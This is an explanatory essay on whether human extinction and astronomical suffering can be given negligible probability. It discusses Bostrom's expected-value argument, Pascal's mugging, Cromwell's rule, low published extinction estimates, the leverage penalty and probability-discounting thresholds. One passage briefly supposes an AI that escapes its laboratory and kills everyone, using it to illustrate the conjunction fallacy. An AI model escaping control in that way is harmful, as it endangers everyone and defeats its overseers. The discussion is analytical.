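# Can extinction and astronomical suffering be given negligible probability?

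## What the scenarios are and what "negligible" can mean

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. Over the past two decades, several philosophers have argued that lowering the chance of such an event even very slightly could do more good than almost any other use of money or effort. They multiply the chance of saving the future by the number of people who might live in it, and that number is so large that even a small chance counts for a great deal. This reasoning provides much of the support for longtermism, the view that the effects of our acts on the far future matter most in deciding what to do.

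A common response is that the catastrophes are so far-fetched that people may as well treat their probability as zero. The argument would then fail at its first step, because zero times an enormous number is zero. Whether this response works depends on which catastrophes its defenders have in mind and what they mean by "negligible", the word they usually use instead of "zero".

### The scenarios

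Extinction is the plainest case, but it needs careful definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe would be dying out early. It also would not matter in itself if *Homo sapiens* disappeared because our descendants had evolved into another species just as intelligent and sentient. She therefore defines the catastrophe as "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". A pandemic that killed everyone in the next century would fit this definition.

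Some existential catastrophes leave people alive. Greaves lists a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in misery, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. Showing that nothing could kill everyone would therefore not show that existential catastrophe has negligible probability. Greaves adds that there is dispute over whether extinction would be bad. That it would be bad follows easily if the value of a world is the sum of the welfare in it, but much less easily on some other views in population ethics.

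An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works mainly on s-risks, gives an example in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), in which an event adds 10²⁵ unhappy individuals to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. The happy individuals would outnumber the unhappy ones by ten billion to one, so most of the future's value would survive and the event would not be an existential catastrophe. Yet there would be about a hundred trillion times as many unhappy individuals as humans who have ever lived (roughly 10¹¹). S-risks and existential risks can also overlap, as they would under a permanent regime that tortured most of its subjects.

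### Credence, expected value and Bostrom's calculation

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks she is more likely than not to go to the office tomorrow has a credence above 0.5 that she will.

Expected value combines credences with stakes by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a coin game that costs $1 to play and pays $3 on heads and nothing on tails. A player is equally likely to gain $2 or lose $1, so the expected value of playing is $1 − $0.50, or 50 cents. The expected value of not playing is zero. In standard decision theory, the rational choice is the option with the highest expected value, so a person who cares only about the money should play.

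Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, applied the same rule to the future of humanity in a 2013 paper. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, quotes the key sentence. Bostrom starts from an estimate that a civilisation originating on Earth could support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. He gives the estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and asks what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". The sum goes like this:

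- Lives at stake, after allowing for doubt: 10⁵² × 0.01 = 10⁵⁰.
- Reduction in risk: 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰.
- Expected lives saved: 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰.

Bostrom writes that the reduction is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰, lives. That is too low by a factor of ten billion. A reader asked about the discrepancy on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, and another user redid the multiplication and also got 10³⁰.

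The slip understates Bostrom's case, so correcting it doesn't change his conclusion. People are bothered that an error of ten orders of magnitude makes no practical difference to the calculation. Tarsney observes that on these numbers we should give up doing enormous good in the present even for a chance of success of around 10⁻³⁰, which he takes to mean, for all practical purposes, any chance at all. He doesn't think it irrational to act on such a small chance, but he thinks doing so should be optional.

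Bostrom's more modest version, which leaves out space colonisation and minds that run as software, puts the loss at more than 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save at least a hundred million expected lives. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes this version at the start of a series of posts arguing that such estimates are inflated. Even so, it shows that the argument can produce very large numbers without assuming space colonisation.

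### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

People have long suspected that something has gone wrong here. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that a person unsure whether God exists should bet that he does. If God exists, the believer's reward is infinite, and on the usual reading every other outcome has a finite value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the expected value of betting on God as ∞ × p + f × (1 − p), where p is the person's credence that God exists and f is the finite value of believing in God if he does not exist. For any ordinary p above zero, whether one half or one in a trillion, this sum is infinite, while the expected value of betting against God is finite.

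Pascal's wager gives an atheist no reason to bet on God if they assign God's existence a probability of zero, because infinity times zero is conventionally zero. Critics have also objected that an infinite reward makes no sense, or that equally good reasoning supports betting on any number of rival gods.

The stakes in Bostrom's calculation are finite, so a later puzzle is the closer comparison. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named it "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned it into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal reasonably refuses, because the more money the man promises, the less likely he is to have it. The mugger then claims magical powers and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal puts the chance that the man has the powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion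 (10⁻¹⁶). The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days (10¹⁸), which makes the expected gain 100 days for the one Pascal would give up, so he hands over the wallet.

Almost everyone thinks Pascal has made a mistake, but it is hard to find the faulty step. Lowering his credence further helps only if it falls as fast as the promised payoff grows. Kosonen (2022) notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that the mugger can always raise the payoff until the deal looks good, so long as Pascal gives some credence to his delivering any finite amount and sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan compare the case to the rival gods and say that Pascal may discount the mugger's story if it is symmetric with many other possibilities that nobody happens to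 have mentioned.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, by the philosopher Dylan Balfour, presents a version of Pascal's mugging without magic. A stranger in a pub tells one of Pascal's descendants that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The stranger says that the brewery that makes the local ale also develops vaccines but is £2 short on its electricity bill, so buying him a pint will save the world. The descendant has a credence of one in a billion that the plague is real and, if it is, one in a million that the brewery story is true. His credence that both are true is therefore one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, about ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) lives are at stake, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

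Pascal objects that humanity will probably go extinct from some other cause before the billion years are up. He puts that at 99 per cent and cuts the value of the pint to a hundredth, which still leaves a tenth of a life for £2. (Balfour's mugger, counting 20,000 days to a life, calls this two hundred days. It is two thousand.)

The mugger then points out that every act has some tiny chance of dooming humanity. Driving to one grocery shop rather than another might mean colliding with an envoy on the way to sign a peace treaty. Pascal replies that he can invent an equally silly story about the other shop. The mugger accepts this but denies that the two risks will be exactly equal. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, even a minute difference is enough to determine which shop Pascal should choose. This is a problem for any reply that relies on far-fetched possibilities cancelling out.

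### The chance of a catastrophe and the chance of preventing it

Balfour's Pascal has two credences, one in the plague and one in the pint's power to stop it. Arguments about existential risk often conflate the two. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) already distinguished them, counting a risk as more serious, other things equal, if it is probable and if our actions can significantly change that probability. Kosonen also treats the probability of a catastrophe separately from the probability of making a difference.

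Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 10 per cent, and a donation lowers it to 9.9999999999 per cent. Nobody would call the risk negligible, but a reasonable person might well call the donation's effect negligible, since it lowers the probability by one in a trillion. Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰ likewise measures how much an act changes the risk, not how large the risk is. A critic who thinks he is worried about a catastrophe with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ has misread him.

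### Four things "negligible" might mean

Sometimes people who call extinction negligible mean that it is impossible: the story belongs with perpetual motion machines, and the right credence is zero.

Others mean that nobody can put a number on the probability. Some critics of Pascal's wager similarly hold that a person with no evidence either way should assign no probability to God's existence at all, which leaves the wager without an expected value. But a probability that nobody can estimate is not necessarily small. If the chance of averting a catastrophe might be anywhere from one in a million to one in 10²⁰, and 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, then the expected benefit is anywhere from ten billion lives to a ten-thousandth of a life. That range is a reason to distrust any confident claim about the value of the work, including the claim that it has none.

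"Negligible" can also mean that a probability is below a threshold for decisions. Someone with this view may accept that the catastrophe is possible, and even estimate its probability, but hold that sensible people ignore chances below a certain level however much is at stake. The view doesn't apply to risks above the threshold. The risk of existential catastrophe would presumably be above it if the philosopher Toby Ord is right to put that risk at one in six over the next century.

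Finally, "negligible" can mean that the probability is small enough that the same money does more good elsewhere. Here the stakes do count. Suppose a health charity can save a life for £4,000. Then giving it £2 saves 0.0005 lives in expectation. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the pint of ale does worse than the charity only if its chance of saving humanity is below 5 × 10⁻²⁰. Pascal's one in a quadrillion is 20,000 times higher than that. He could reasonably say that his first guess was far too high, but he would have to defend the lower number.

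A person can apply any of these meanings to the catastrophe or to the act meant to prevent it. They can consistently think that extinction is fairly likely and that their own chance of preventing it is negligible.

### Why Bayesians refuse to go to zero

Of the four, only "impossible" would stop Bostrom's multiplication whatever the stakes without changing the rule of maximising expected value. It is also the weakest. Bayesians object to it. They hold that a rational person has credences that obey the laws of probability and revises them as evidence comes in. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* states that nobody should give an event probability 0 unless logic can show it to be false, or probability 1 unless logic can show it to be true. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this Bayesian advice Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it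 possible you may be mistaken".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes updating in two steps. On receiving new evidence, a person lowers to zero the credence of every possibility the evidence excludes, then rescales the remaining credences so that they again add up to 1. Rescaling is multiplication, so a possibility that already has zero credence stays at zero.

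Balfour's plague can serve as an example. Call the claim that the organisation exists H, and suppose that inspectors find a hidden laboratory growing a new airborne pathogen in bulk. Call this evidence E. Suppose it had a 90 per cent chance of turning up if H is true, and a chance of only 9 in 10 million if H is false, which makes it a million times likelier on H. Bayes' theorem gives the new credence:

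P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

With a prior credence of one in a billion, the numerator is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ and the denominator is the same number plus about 9 × 10⁻⁷, which gives a posterior of roughly one in a thousand. A second, independent finding of the same strength would multiply the odds by another million, from about 1,000 to 1 against to about 1,000 to 1 in favour. With a prior of zero, the numerator is 0.9 × 0, so the posterior stays at zero however many laboratories the inspectors find.

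| Credence in the plague at the start | After the first finding | After the second finding |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | About 0.1% | About 99.9% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |

Lindley thought the lower row "surely absurd". Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes his advice to leave a little probability even for the moon being made of green cheese, since otherwise an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese will not change your mind.

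A self-contradictory claim may have probability zero, and some atheists say that God's existence is such a claim. When the possible outcomes form a continuum, standard probability theory also gives zero to events that can happen, such as an infinitely sharp dart landing on one exact point. Some Bayesians require only that a person's credences be consistent with one another, which can allow a zero. These cases give little support to someone who wants to dismiss extinction or astronomical suffering. It is not contradictory for a species to die out or for there to be far more suffering than there has been so far, and neither outcome resembles the dart hitting one exact point. Someone who asks only for consistency may keep the zero, but he could then never learn from evidence that he was wrong.

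But Cromwell's rule sets no minimum above zero. Lindley was content with a one-in-a-million probability that the moon is made of green cheese, and someone who gives extinction one chance in 10⁶⁰ also complies with the rule. Even with Bostrom's 10⁵⁰ expected lives at stake, removing a risk that small would save, on average, one ten-billionth of a life. A sceptic can therefore stop calling extinction impossible and still treat its probability as negligible, if he can justify a number that low, show that no number can be given, or show that a sensible person may ignore a probability that is merely small.

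## The view that the scenarios are too implausible to count

### Who says zero and who says low

Very few sceptics put the chance of human extinction at exactly zero. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, 10 of 161 forecasters gave a probability of 0 to extinction through nuclear war by 2100, though they may have rounded down. Four were experts and six were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

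Most people who publicly dismiss the scenarios make a weaker claim. *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, calls the prospect of superintelligent AI "remote" and repeats a remark attributed to the computer scientist Andrew Ng that worrying about existential risk from AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But it tells policymakers that they will have to face the risk eventually.

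Brookings based part of its case on the claim that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of a human technician. That claim was about the agents of mid-2025 and cannot settle what later ones will do. The commentary also cites a 2023 paper by the computer scientists Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, who argue that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. They may be right, but their argument covers only one technology and gives no probability of extinction.

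Other critics also call the probability low but not negligible, or don't dispute it at all. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) attack the values and methods of existential risk studies, but call the growing academic attention to extinction "commendable and overdue". A commenter under *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* puts the chance that nuclear weapons alone and directly kill everyone by 2100 well below 0.1 per cent. RAND researchers who studied extinction from AI in 2025 found it very hard to bring about but could not rule it out. The sceptic therefore needs arguments that lower the probability a great deal, and there are four main candidates.

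### Nothing like it has happened

The sceptic's best evidence is the historical record, in which no technology has ended the human species or come close. Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected the figures on war for *Can a war cause human extinction*. In the worst year between 1816 and 2014, combatant deaths in war equalled 0.15 per cent of the world's population. The population grew by about 2 per cent during the First World War and by nearly 5 per cent during the Second.

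People who predict disaster have a poor record too. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* warned in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the following decade. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023.

However, the record is much too short to support a probability near zero. If humanity had run a 0.1 per cent risk of destroying itself every year since 1945, it would have had a 92 per cent chance of surviving until now. At 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been 44 per cent. Eighty years of survival are therefore too few to distinguish an annual risk of one in a thousand from one in a trillion. Also, nobody would be around to record an extinction, although Grilo replies that people would have survived to record wars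 that killed a tenth of humanity, and there have been none.

The record for natural hazards is far longer, since *Homo sapiens* has survived them for some 300,000 years. But Baum (2022), in *Assessing natural global catastrophic risks*, finds flaws in the inference from past survival to present safety, and argues that the risk of global catastrophe from natural causes may be significantly larger than earlier analyses found. The most recent volcanic super-eruption happened about 26,000 years ago, before anyone farmed, so we cannot infer from the record how a civilisation that depends on global food trade would cope with one.

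The failed prophecies are a good reason to trust prophets less, but we can't infer from them how far the true probability is below the prophets' figures.

### The lowest estimates in print

In early 2024, Grilo used the record of past wars to estimate the probability of human extinction from nuclear war in a randomly chosen year between 2025 and 2050. He put it at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about one in 170 billion. This was the geometric mean of two other estimates (the square root of their product).

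The first estimate came from *Can a war cause human extinction*, which fitted 111 kinds of statistical curve to combatant deaths in the deadliest tenth of the years since 1816, then calculated the annual probability of a war killing everyone under each curve. Assuming that combatants make up half of all war deaths, the median probability across the 100 best-fitting curves was 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year.

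The data hardly constrain this number. More than a hundred of the curves fit almost equally well, and they imply annual risks from zero to 15.7 per cent. A power law, a common choice in studies of war, gives about 0.012 per cent a year. Grilo objects that a power law sets no upper limit on deaths, so it allows a war to kill more people than exist. That is a fair reason to think it overestimates the risk, but it leaves open which curve to use instead. Aaron Clauset, who has worked in this area for 20 years, told him that such calculations "are fun, but they are not science". Grilo accepts that his estimates could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

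In the discussion of *Can a war cause human extinction*, Stephen Clare conceded that his own earlier estimate, which was close to the power law's, was too high, but he thought Grilo's was too low. A probability of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ means one extinction-level war in more than 15 trillion years, over a thousand times the age of the universe. Clare could not reconcile this with a world that has 12,000 nuclear warheads and continuing research on biological weapons. He added that about a third of the data come from wars before 1900, and that new weapons and globalisation have since changed how large a war can get.

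They also disagreed about averaging. Clare preferred some kind of mean to the median. The simple mean of the 33 curves that fit best is still an astronomically small risk, but adding the 34th, which gives 0.0219 per cent, raises the mean to about six in a million. Grilo thinks it absurd for one model to have so much influence, but ignoring it seems worse if there is even a modest chance that it is right.

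Grilo's second estimate looked at nuclear war directly, by multiplying three numbers:

- a 1.31 per cent chance each year that someone detonates a nuclear weapon as an act of war, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus;
- a 4.22 per cent chance that, if so, smoke in the upper atmosphere cuts harvests until the world cannot produce enough calories for everyone;
- a one-in-a-million chance that such a shortfall leads to extinction.

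The product is 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰, and it is so small mainly because of the last factor. Grilo chose one in a million because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. One reader objected that this is a species' risk in an ordinary year, whereas the calculation needs the risk in a year of global famine. Grilo replied that humans are normally much safer than other mammals, and that only a famine would make their risk similar to a typical species'. This is possible, but it is a guess. The climate scientist Luke Oman once guessed that a very severe nuclear winter would have between a one-in-100,000 and a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone. If the last factor is one in 10,000, the annual risk becomes 5.5 × 10⁻⁸. If it is one in 100, the risk becomes 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, close to the median forecast of the tournament's superforecasters for the period to 2050. People who accept the first two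 factors can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of 10,000, because nobody has measured the third.

The calculation also leaves out most indirect effects. The commenter who gave the low figure under *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* applied it only to nuclear weapons, because biological weapons and drone swarms used by states in the same war might kill people who had survived the bombs.

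The asteroid figure has a firmer basis. Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, assumes that only an object about 100 km across would cause human extinction, since a 10 km impact would leave safe places to survive. He excludes asteroids of that size because astronomers would probably see them coming centuries ahead, which leaves giant comets on long orbits. He estimates that about 1.5 of these comets cross the Earth's path, and that each returns about every 165,000 years with a 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ chance of hitting the Earth each time. This gives an extinction probability of 2.2 × 10⁻¹² over the next hundred years, which Grilo divided by a hundred to get 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year.

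Salotti calls his count of comets very approximate. The size threshold may matter more. An anonymous reviewer of Grilo's work guessed that comets over 10 km across have a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction and are 500 times as common as the giants, which would make the risk a hundred times higher. Even that risk would be tiny, and a sceptic has good reason to call extinction by comet negligible in any one year.

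But Grilo, who gives the lowest estimates, doesn't think every extinction scenario is this improbable. He puts the annual risk of extinction from AI at about one in 100,000, more than a million times his figure for nuclear war, and thinks donors who want to prevent extinction should concentrate on AI.

### Detailed stories feel likelier than they are

Accounts of how humanity might end often read like film scripts, and a good story can make an event seem more probable than it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in the early 1980s. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The invasion made the break in relations easier to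 imagine, and the second group gave the higher probability. This is the conjunction fallacy, an error because two events together can never be more probable than one of them alone.

A sceptic can say the same about a story in which a laboratory builds a dangerous machine, the machine escapes, nobody stops it and it kills everyone. If such a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, the whole story has an 11 per cent chance. At 50 per cent a step, the chance is about one in a thousand. Thorstad has made a related objection to the argument that advanced AI systems would seek power.

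This is a good argument against believing any one story, but it doesn't easily make the probability negligible. If each step has a 50 per cent chance, a story needs about 40 steps before its probability falls to one in a trillion. To get a number that low from a shorter story, a sceptic has to show that some of the steps are very unlikely in themselves.

Extinction also doesn't depend on any one scenario. Adding steps to a scenario makes it less likely, but the chance of extinction grows with the number of ways it could happen. A hundred separate routes with a chance of one in 10,000 each would together give a chance of about 1 per cent. People who find the details hard to imagine may even underestimate the total, since they leave out routes that nobody has thought of.

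### Invented catastrophes that cancel out

The sceptic can also accept that far-fetched catastrophes are possible but deny that they give us any reason to act. If a donation might save humanity by some unlikely chain of events, it might just as easily doom humanity by another. Hiller and Hasan relied on this kind of symmetry in their reply to the mugger, as did Pascal in defending his choice of grocery shop.

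The symmetry is plausible only until there is evidence on one side. Astronomers who track comets might conceivably cause a disaster, but tracking has a known way of helping and no known way of harming that is comparably strong. A sceptic would also need to know a great deal to claim that the chances cancel, because they must cancel very precisely. For the health charity to come out ahead of Balfour's pint of ale, the chances that £2 saves humanity and that it dooms humanity must differ by less than 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

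A more serious version relies on harms that people can describe. Cremer and Kemp warn of "response risk", the danger that measures against existential risk will harm humanity, and say that history offers many precedents. A reader of one of Grilo's essays suggested that preventing extinction might make both very good and very bad futures more likely. If so, someone who fears astronomical suffering cannot assume that survival is a gain. These harms may or may not outweigh the benefits, and nothing guarantees that the two cancel out, so the harms have to be estimated.

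### The leverage penalty

Only one of the four arguments grows stronger as the stakes rise. It comes from the economist Robin Hanson, and Yudkowsky discussed it as the "leverage penalty" in his 2013 essay *Pascal's Muggle*. Suppose someone tells you that the lives of N people depend on what you do next. If N people's lives all depend on one person, only about one person in N can be in that position. So before looking at any evidence, you should give at most about 1/N credence to the claim that you are that person.

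In Balfour's example of the pint of ale, Pascal's descendant has a credence of 10⁻¹⁵ in the stranger's story, so with 10¹⁶ lives at stake the pint saves ten lives in expectation. The leverage penalty multiplies his credence by 10⁻¹⁶, which lowers it to 10⁻³¹ and the expected benefit to 10⁻¹⁵ lives. The stranger can't increase this benefit by raising the stakes. If he claims that 10³⁰ lives depend on the pint, the penalty becomes 10⁻³⁰ and the expected benefit is still 10⁻¹⁵ lives.

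The same reasoning could undermine Bostrom's calculation. Under it, our starting credence that the fate of 10⁵⁰ future people depends on the eight billion now alive should be at most about 10¹⁰ ÷ 10⁵⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. The expected number of future lives at stake then falls to around 10¹⁰, roughly one for each person alive today, so future lives no longer vastly outnumber present ones in the calculation.

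The problem arises when there is evidence. Suppose there are independent findings, each a million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, like the hidden laboratory in Balfour's plague story. The table shows how many such findings are needed to make the claim more likely than not.

| People said to depend on you | Highest starting credence | Findings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 |
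| 10⁵⁰ | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 9 |
| 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 in 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ | About 1.7 × 10⁹⁹ |

The first two rows set demanding but reasonable standards of evidence. The third requires more evidence than any human being could take in, given that the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who openly performs miracles while his listener keeps insisting that the evidence is insufficient. A rule that requires this response looks wrong because no experience could correct the listener's error. Lindley thought a credence of zero absurd for much the same reason.

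For a future of the size Bostrom describes, evidence could still overcome the penalty, so the dispute is over whether we have enough. Only about 10¹¹ humans have been born so far, which might suggest that we live early, but a defender of the penalty can answer that we would see the same thing if humanity were going to die out soon. Evidence that the future can be enormous, such as proof that people can settle other star systems, would help, but so far we have much less of it.

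Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached a milder conclusion by another route, in a passage that Grilo quotes in the discussion of *Can a war cause human extinction*. Suppose an act is estimated to be worth X, with a margin of error as large as X. Karnofsky's formula corrects the estimate to X ÷ (X² + 1). An act estimated to be worth 10 is then worth about 0.1, and one estimated to be worth 1,000 is worth about 0.001, so beyond a certain point, a higher estimate produces a lower corrected value. The result depends on starting with a bell curve for how much good an act can do, which makes extreme values almost impossible. Anyone who thinks that a few acts matter enormously will reject that starting point.

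Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, appeals to a similar intuition. If the future holds 1.4 × 10⁵² lives, then getting humanity through one more year is like getting one person through the next 1.8 × 10⁻³⁵ seconds, and nobody would expect the value of a life to depend on so short a moment. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied under the essay that averting a death that would have happened in that moment adds a great deal to the person's life expectancy, however short the moment. The comparison gives us a reason to doubt that the danger falls in this particular year or century, but the shortness of the period no longer matters if there is good evidence that it does.

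## The view that small enough probabilities should be set to zero

A sceptic about extinction can change the decision rule instead of proving that the probability of extinction is almost zero. Under the new rule, he sets every probability below some threshold to zero before he compares expected values. Philosophers call this probability discounting. The idea is about three hundred years old and began as an answer to a puzzle about gambling.

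### The St Petersburg game

Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if the first head comes on the first flip, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 if it comes on the third, and in general $2ⁿ if it comes on flip number n. The chance that the game ends on flip n is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible ending adds exactly $1 to the expected value. There is no limit on the number of flips:

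½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + … = ∞

A player who maximises expected money should therefore pay any finite price to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking's estimate that few of us would pay even $25. At that price, a player has a 15 in 16 chance of losing money.

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli invented the game. His answer, which *Some thoughts on fanaticism* dates to 1714, was that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". His cousin Daniel's better-known answer was that an extra dollar is worth less to a person the more she already has, so the huge prizes are worth less than they look. Nicolaus's answer works for any prize, but Kosonen notes that the organiser can get round Daniel's by paying in something that doesn't lose its value in this way, perhaps extra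 days of life.

### Where to put the threshold

Nicolaus saw that someone would have to decide how small a probability must be before it is set to zero. Kosonen reports three proposals, from the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon, the mathematician Condorcet and the present-day philosopher Bradley Monton.

| Proposed by | Threshold | Reason | What the game is then worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a man of 56 dies within a day | About $13 |
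| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between a man's chance of dying within a day at 47 and at 37 | About $17 |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | The chance of about 50 tails in a row | About $50 |

The last column follows from the first two. With Buffon's threshold, the player ignores every ending after the thirteenth flip, since the game has only a 1 in 16,384 chance of ending on the fourteenth. Each of the thirteen remaining endings adds $1 to the expected value.

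Buffon's reason is that sensible people don't worry about dying today. But a daily risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 3.6 per cent over a year, and a man of 56 may well buy life insurance because of it. People also wear seat belts on short drives, though the chance that the belt will save them on that trip is far below either of the old thresholds. Monton and Nicholas Smith, who also defends discounting, reply to such objections that a person should judge relevantly similar choices together. That is sensible, but it makes the risk of extinction harder to dismiss on this view. If a lifetime of short drives counts as one risk, a sceptic needs a reason not to add up the risk of extinction over many years too.

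Monton thinks each person may choose their own threshold, within reason. He would call a threshold of one half irrational and an astronomically small one unreasonable. Kosonen finds this freedom acceptable for private choices but less so in ethics, where we want to know which option is better, not just which one somebody prefers.

Which risks can be ignored depends on where the threshold is set. Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion of keeping his word, which is below Monton's threshold, so he can keep his wallet. Balfour's Pascal gave the stranger in the pub one chance in a quadrillion, which is twice the threshold, so he should still buy the stranger a pint. Monton's threshold also doesn't help a sceptic who relies on the lowest published estimates of extinction risk. Grilo's figure for nuclear war, 5.93 × 10⁻¹² a year, is about 12,000 times the threshold. A threshold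 of one in 100 billion would allow the sceptic to ignore a risk of that size, but he would need his own reason for choosing it.

Any threshold gives odd results for probabilities close to it. Under Monton's threshold, a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a large enough prize is better than any given certain good, while a slightly smaller chance is worth nothing. It is hard to see why taking the first gamble would be less objectionable than taking the second. Someone who holds this view would also pay a fixed sum to raise a chance from just below the threshold to just above it, although the view was meant to make such tiny differences irrelevant. Kosonen suggests that a vague threshold might reduce these problems, though it wouldn't remove them.

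### Whether discounting is compulsory

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that we should discount very small probabilities to zero, regardless of the utilities attached to them. (Utility is a measure of how good an outcome is.) He argues that in cases like the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging, people who maximise expected utility will very probably end up "poor and on death's door", and needlessly so.

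Kosonen illustrates the same complaint with a dialogue in which Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. If it lands heads, humanity will settle faraway galaxies and live in bliss. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and then Satan will return with the same offer. The coin is so biased that the chance of even one head in 20 million offers is one in a googolplex, or 1 in 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰. But Satan can make the prize as large as he likes, so Pascal, who maximises expected utility, accepts every time, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years. People often defend maximising expected utility by saying that it works best in the long run, but in this case it almost certainly leads to disaster for as long as the Earth stays habitable.

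Nicholas J. J. Smith, in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), makes the weaker claim that a rational person may, but need not, treat small enough probabilities as zero. He was concerned with the Pasadena game, a relative of the St Petersburg game in which the possible gains and losses add up to different totals depending on the order they are added in. Ignoring the least likely outcomes gives the game a single value. According to Kosonen, Smith's permission might not cover gambles with a finite number of outcomes, and the threshold may differ from one situation to another.

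If Monton is right, a donor who gives money to prevent extinction makes a mistake when the chance she acts on is below the threshold. If Smith is right, she and a sceptic who ignores that chance are both rational, so the sceptic's defence of his own choice gives her no reason to change hers. Smith's permission to ignore small chances might not apply to her donation at all, if it has only finitely many possible results.

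### Two failures of the simplest rule

So far the rule has been only roughly stated. Kosonen calls the simplest exact version Naive Discounting. Let t be the threshold, p(o) the probability of outcome o under some option X, and u(o) its utility. The discounted value of X is then

V(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o) ÷ Σ p(o)

where both sums include only the outcomes with p(o) of at least t. Dividing by the second sum makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again. A person should prefer the option with the higher V.

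The formula's result depends on what counts as one outcome. Suppose humanity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going extinct over the next century, which is above all three thresholds. A century has about 876,600 hours. If each hour carries the same risk, the chance that extinction comes in any particular hour is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, far below the thresholds of Buffon and Condorcet. Someone who counts extinction in each hour as a separate outcome will ignore every one of these outcomes, and so ignore the whole risk. Getting below Monton's threshold would require dividing the century into milliseconds, which the formula also allows.

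The size of the risk hardly matters. Even if humanity were certain to die out within the century, with every hour equally likely, the probability of extinction in any given hour would be only 1 in 876,600. Buffon and Condorcet would ignore all of these probabilities, leaving no terms to sum in the formula.

Kosonen considers treating two outcomes as the same unless a person prefers one to the other. This removes distinctions based on irrelevant details, such as the colour of the asteroid. But if an extra hour of human history has any value, good or bad, extinction at two o'clock and extinction at three still count as different outcomes. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that any theory that ignores improbable possibilities depends on how one divides them up.

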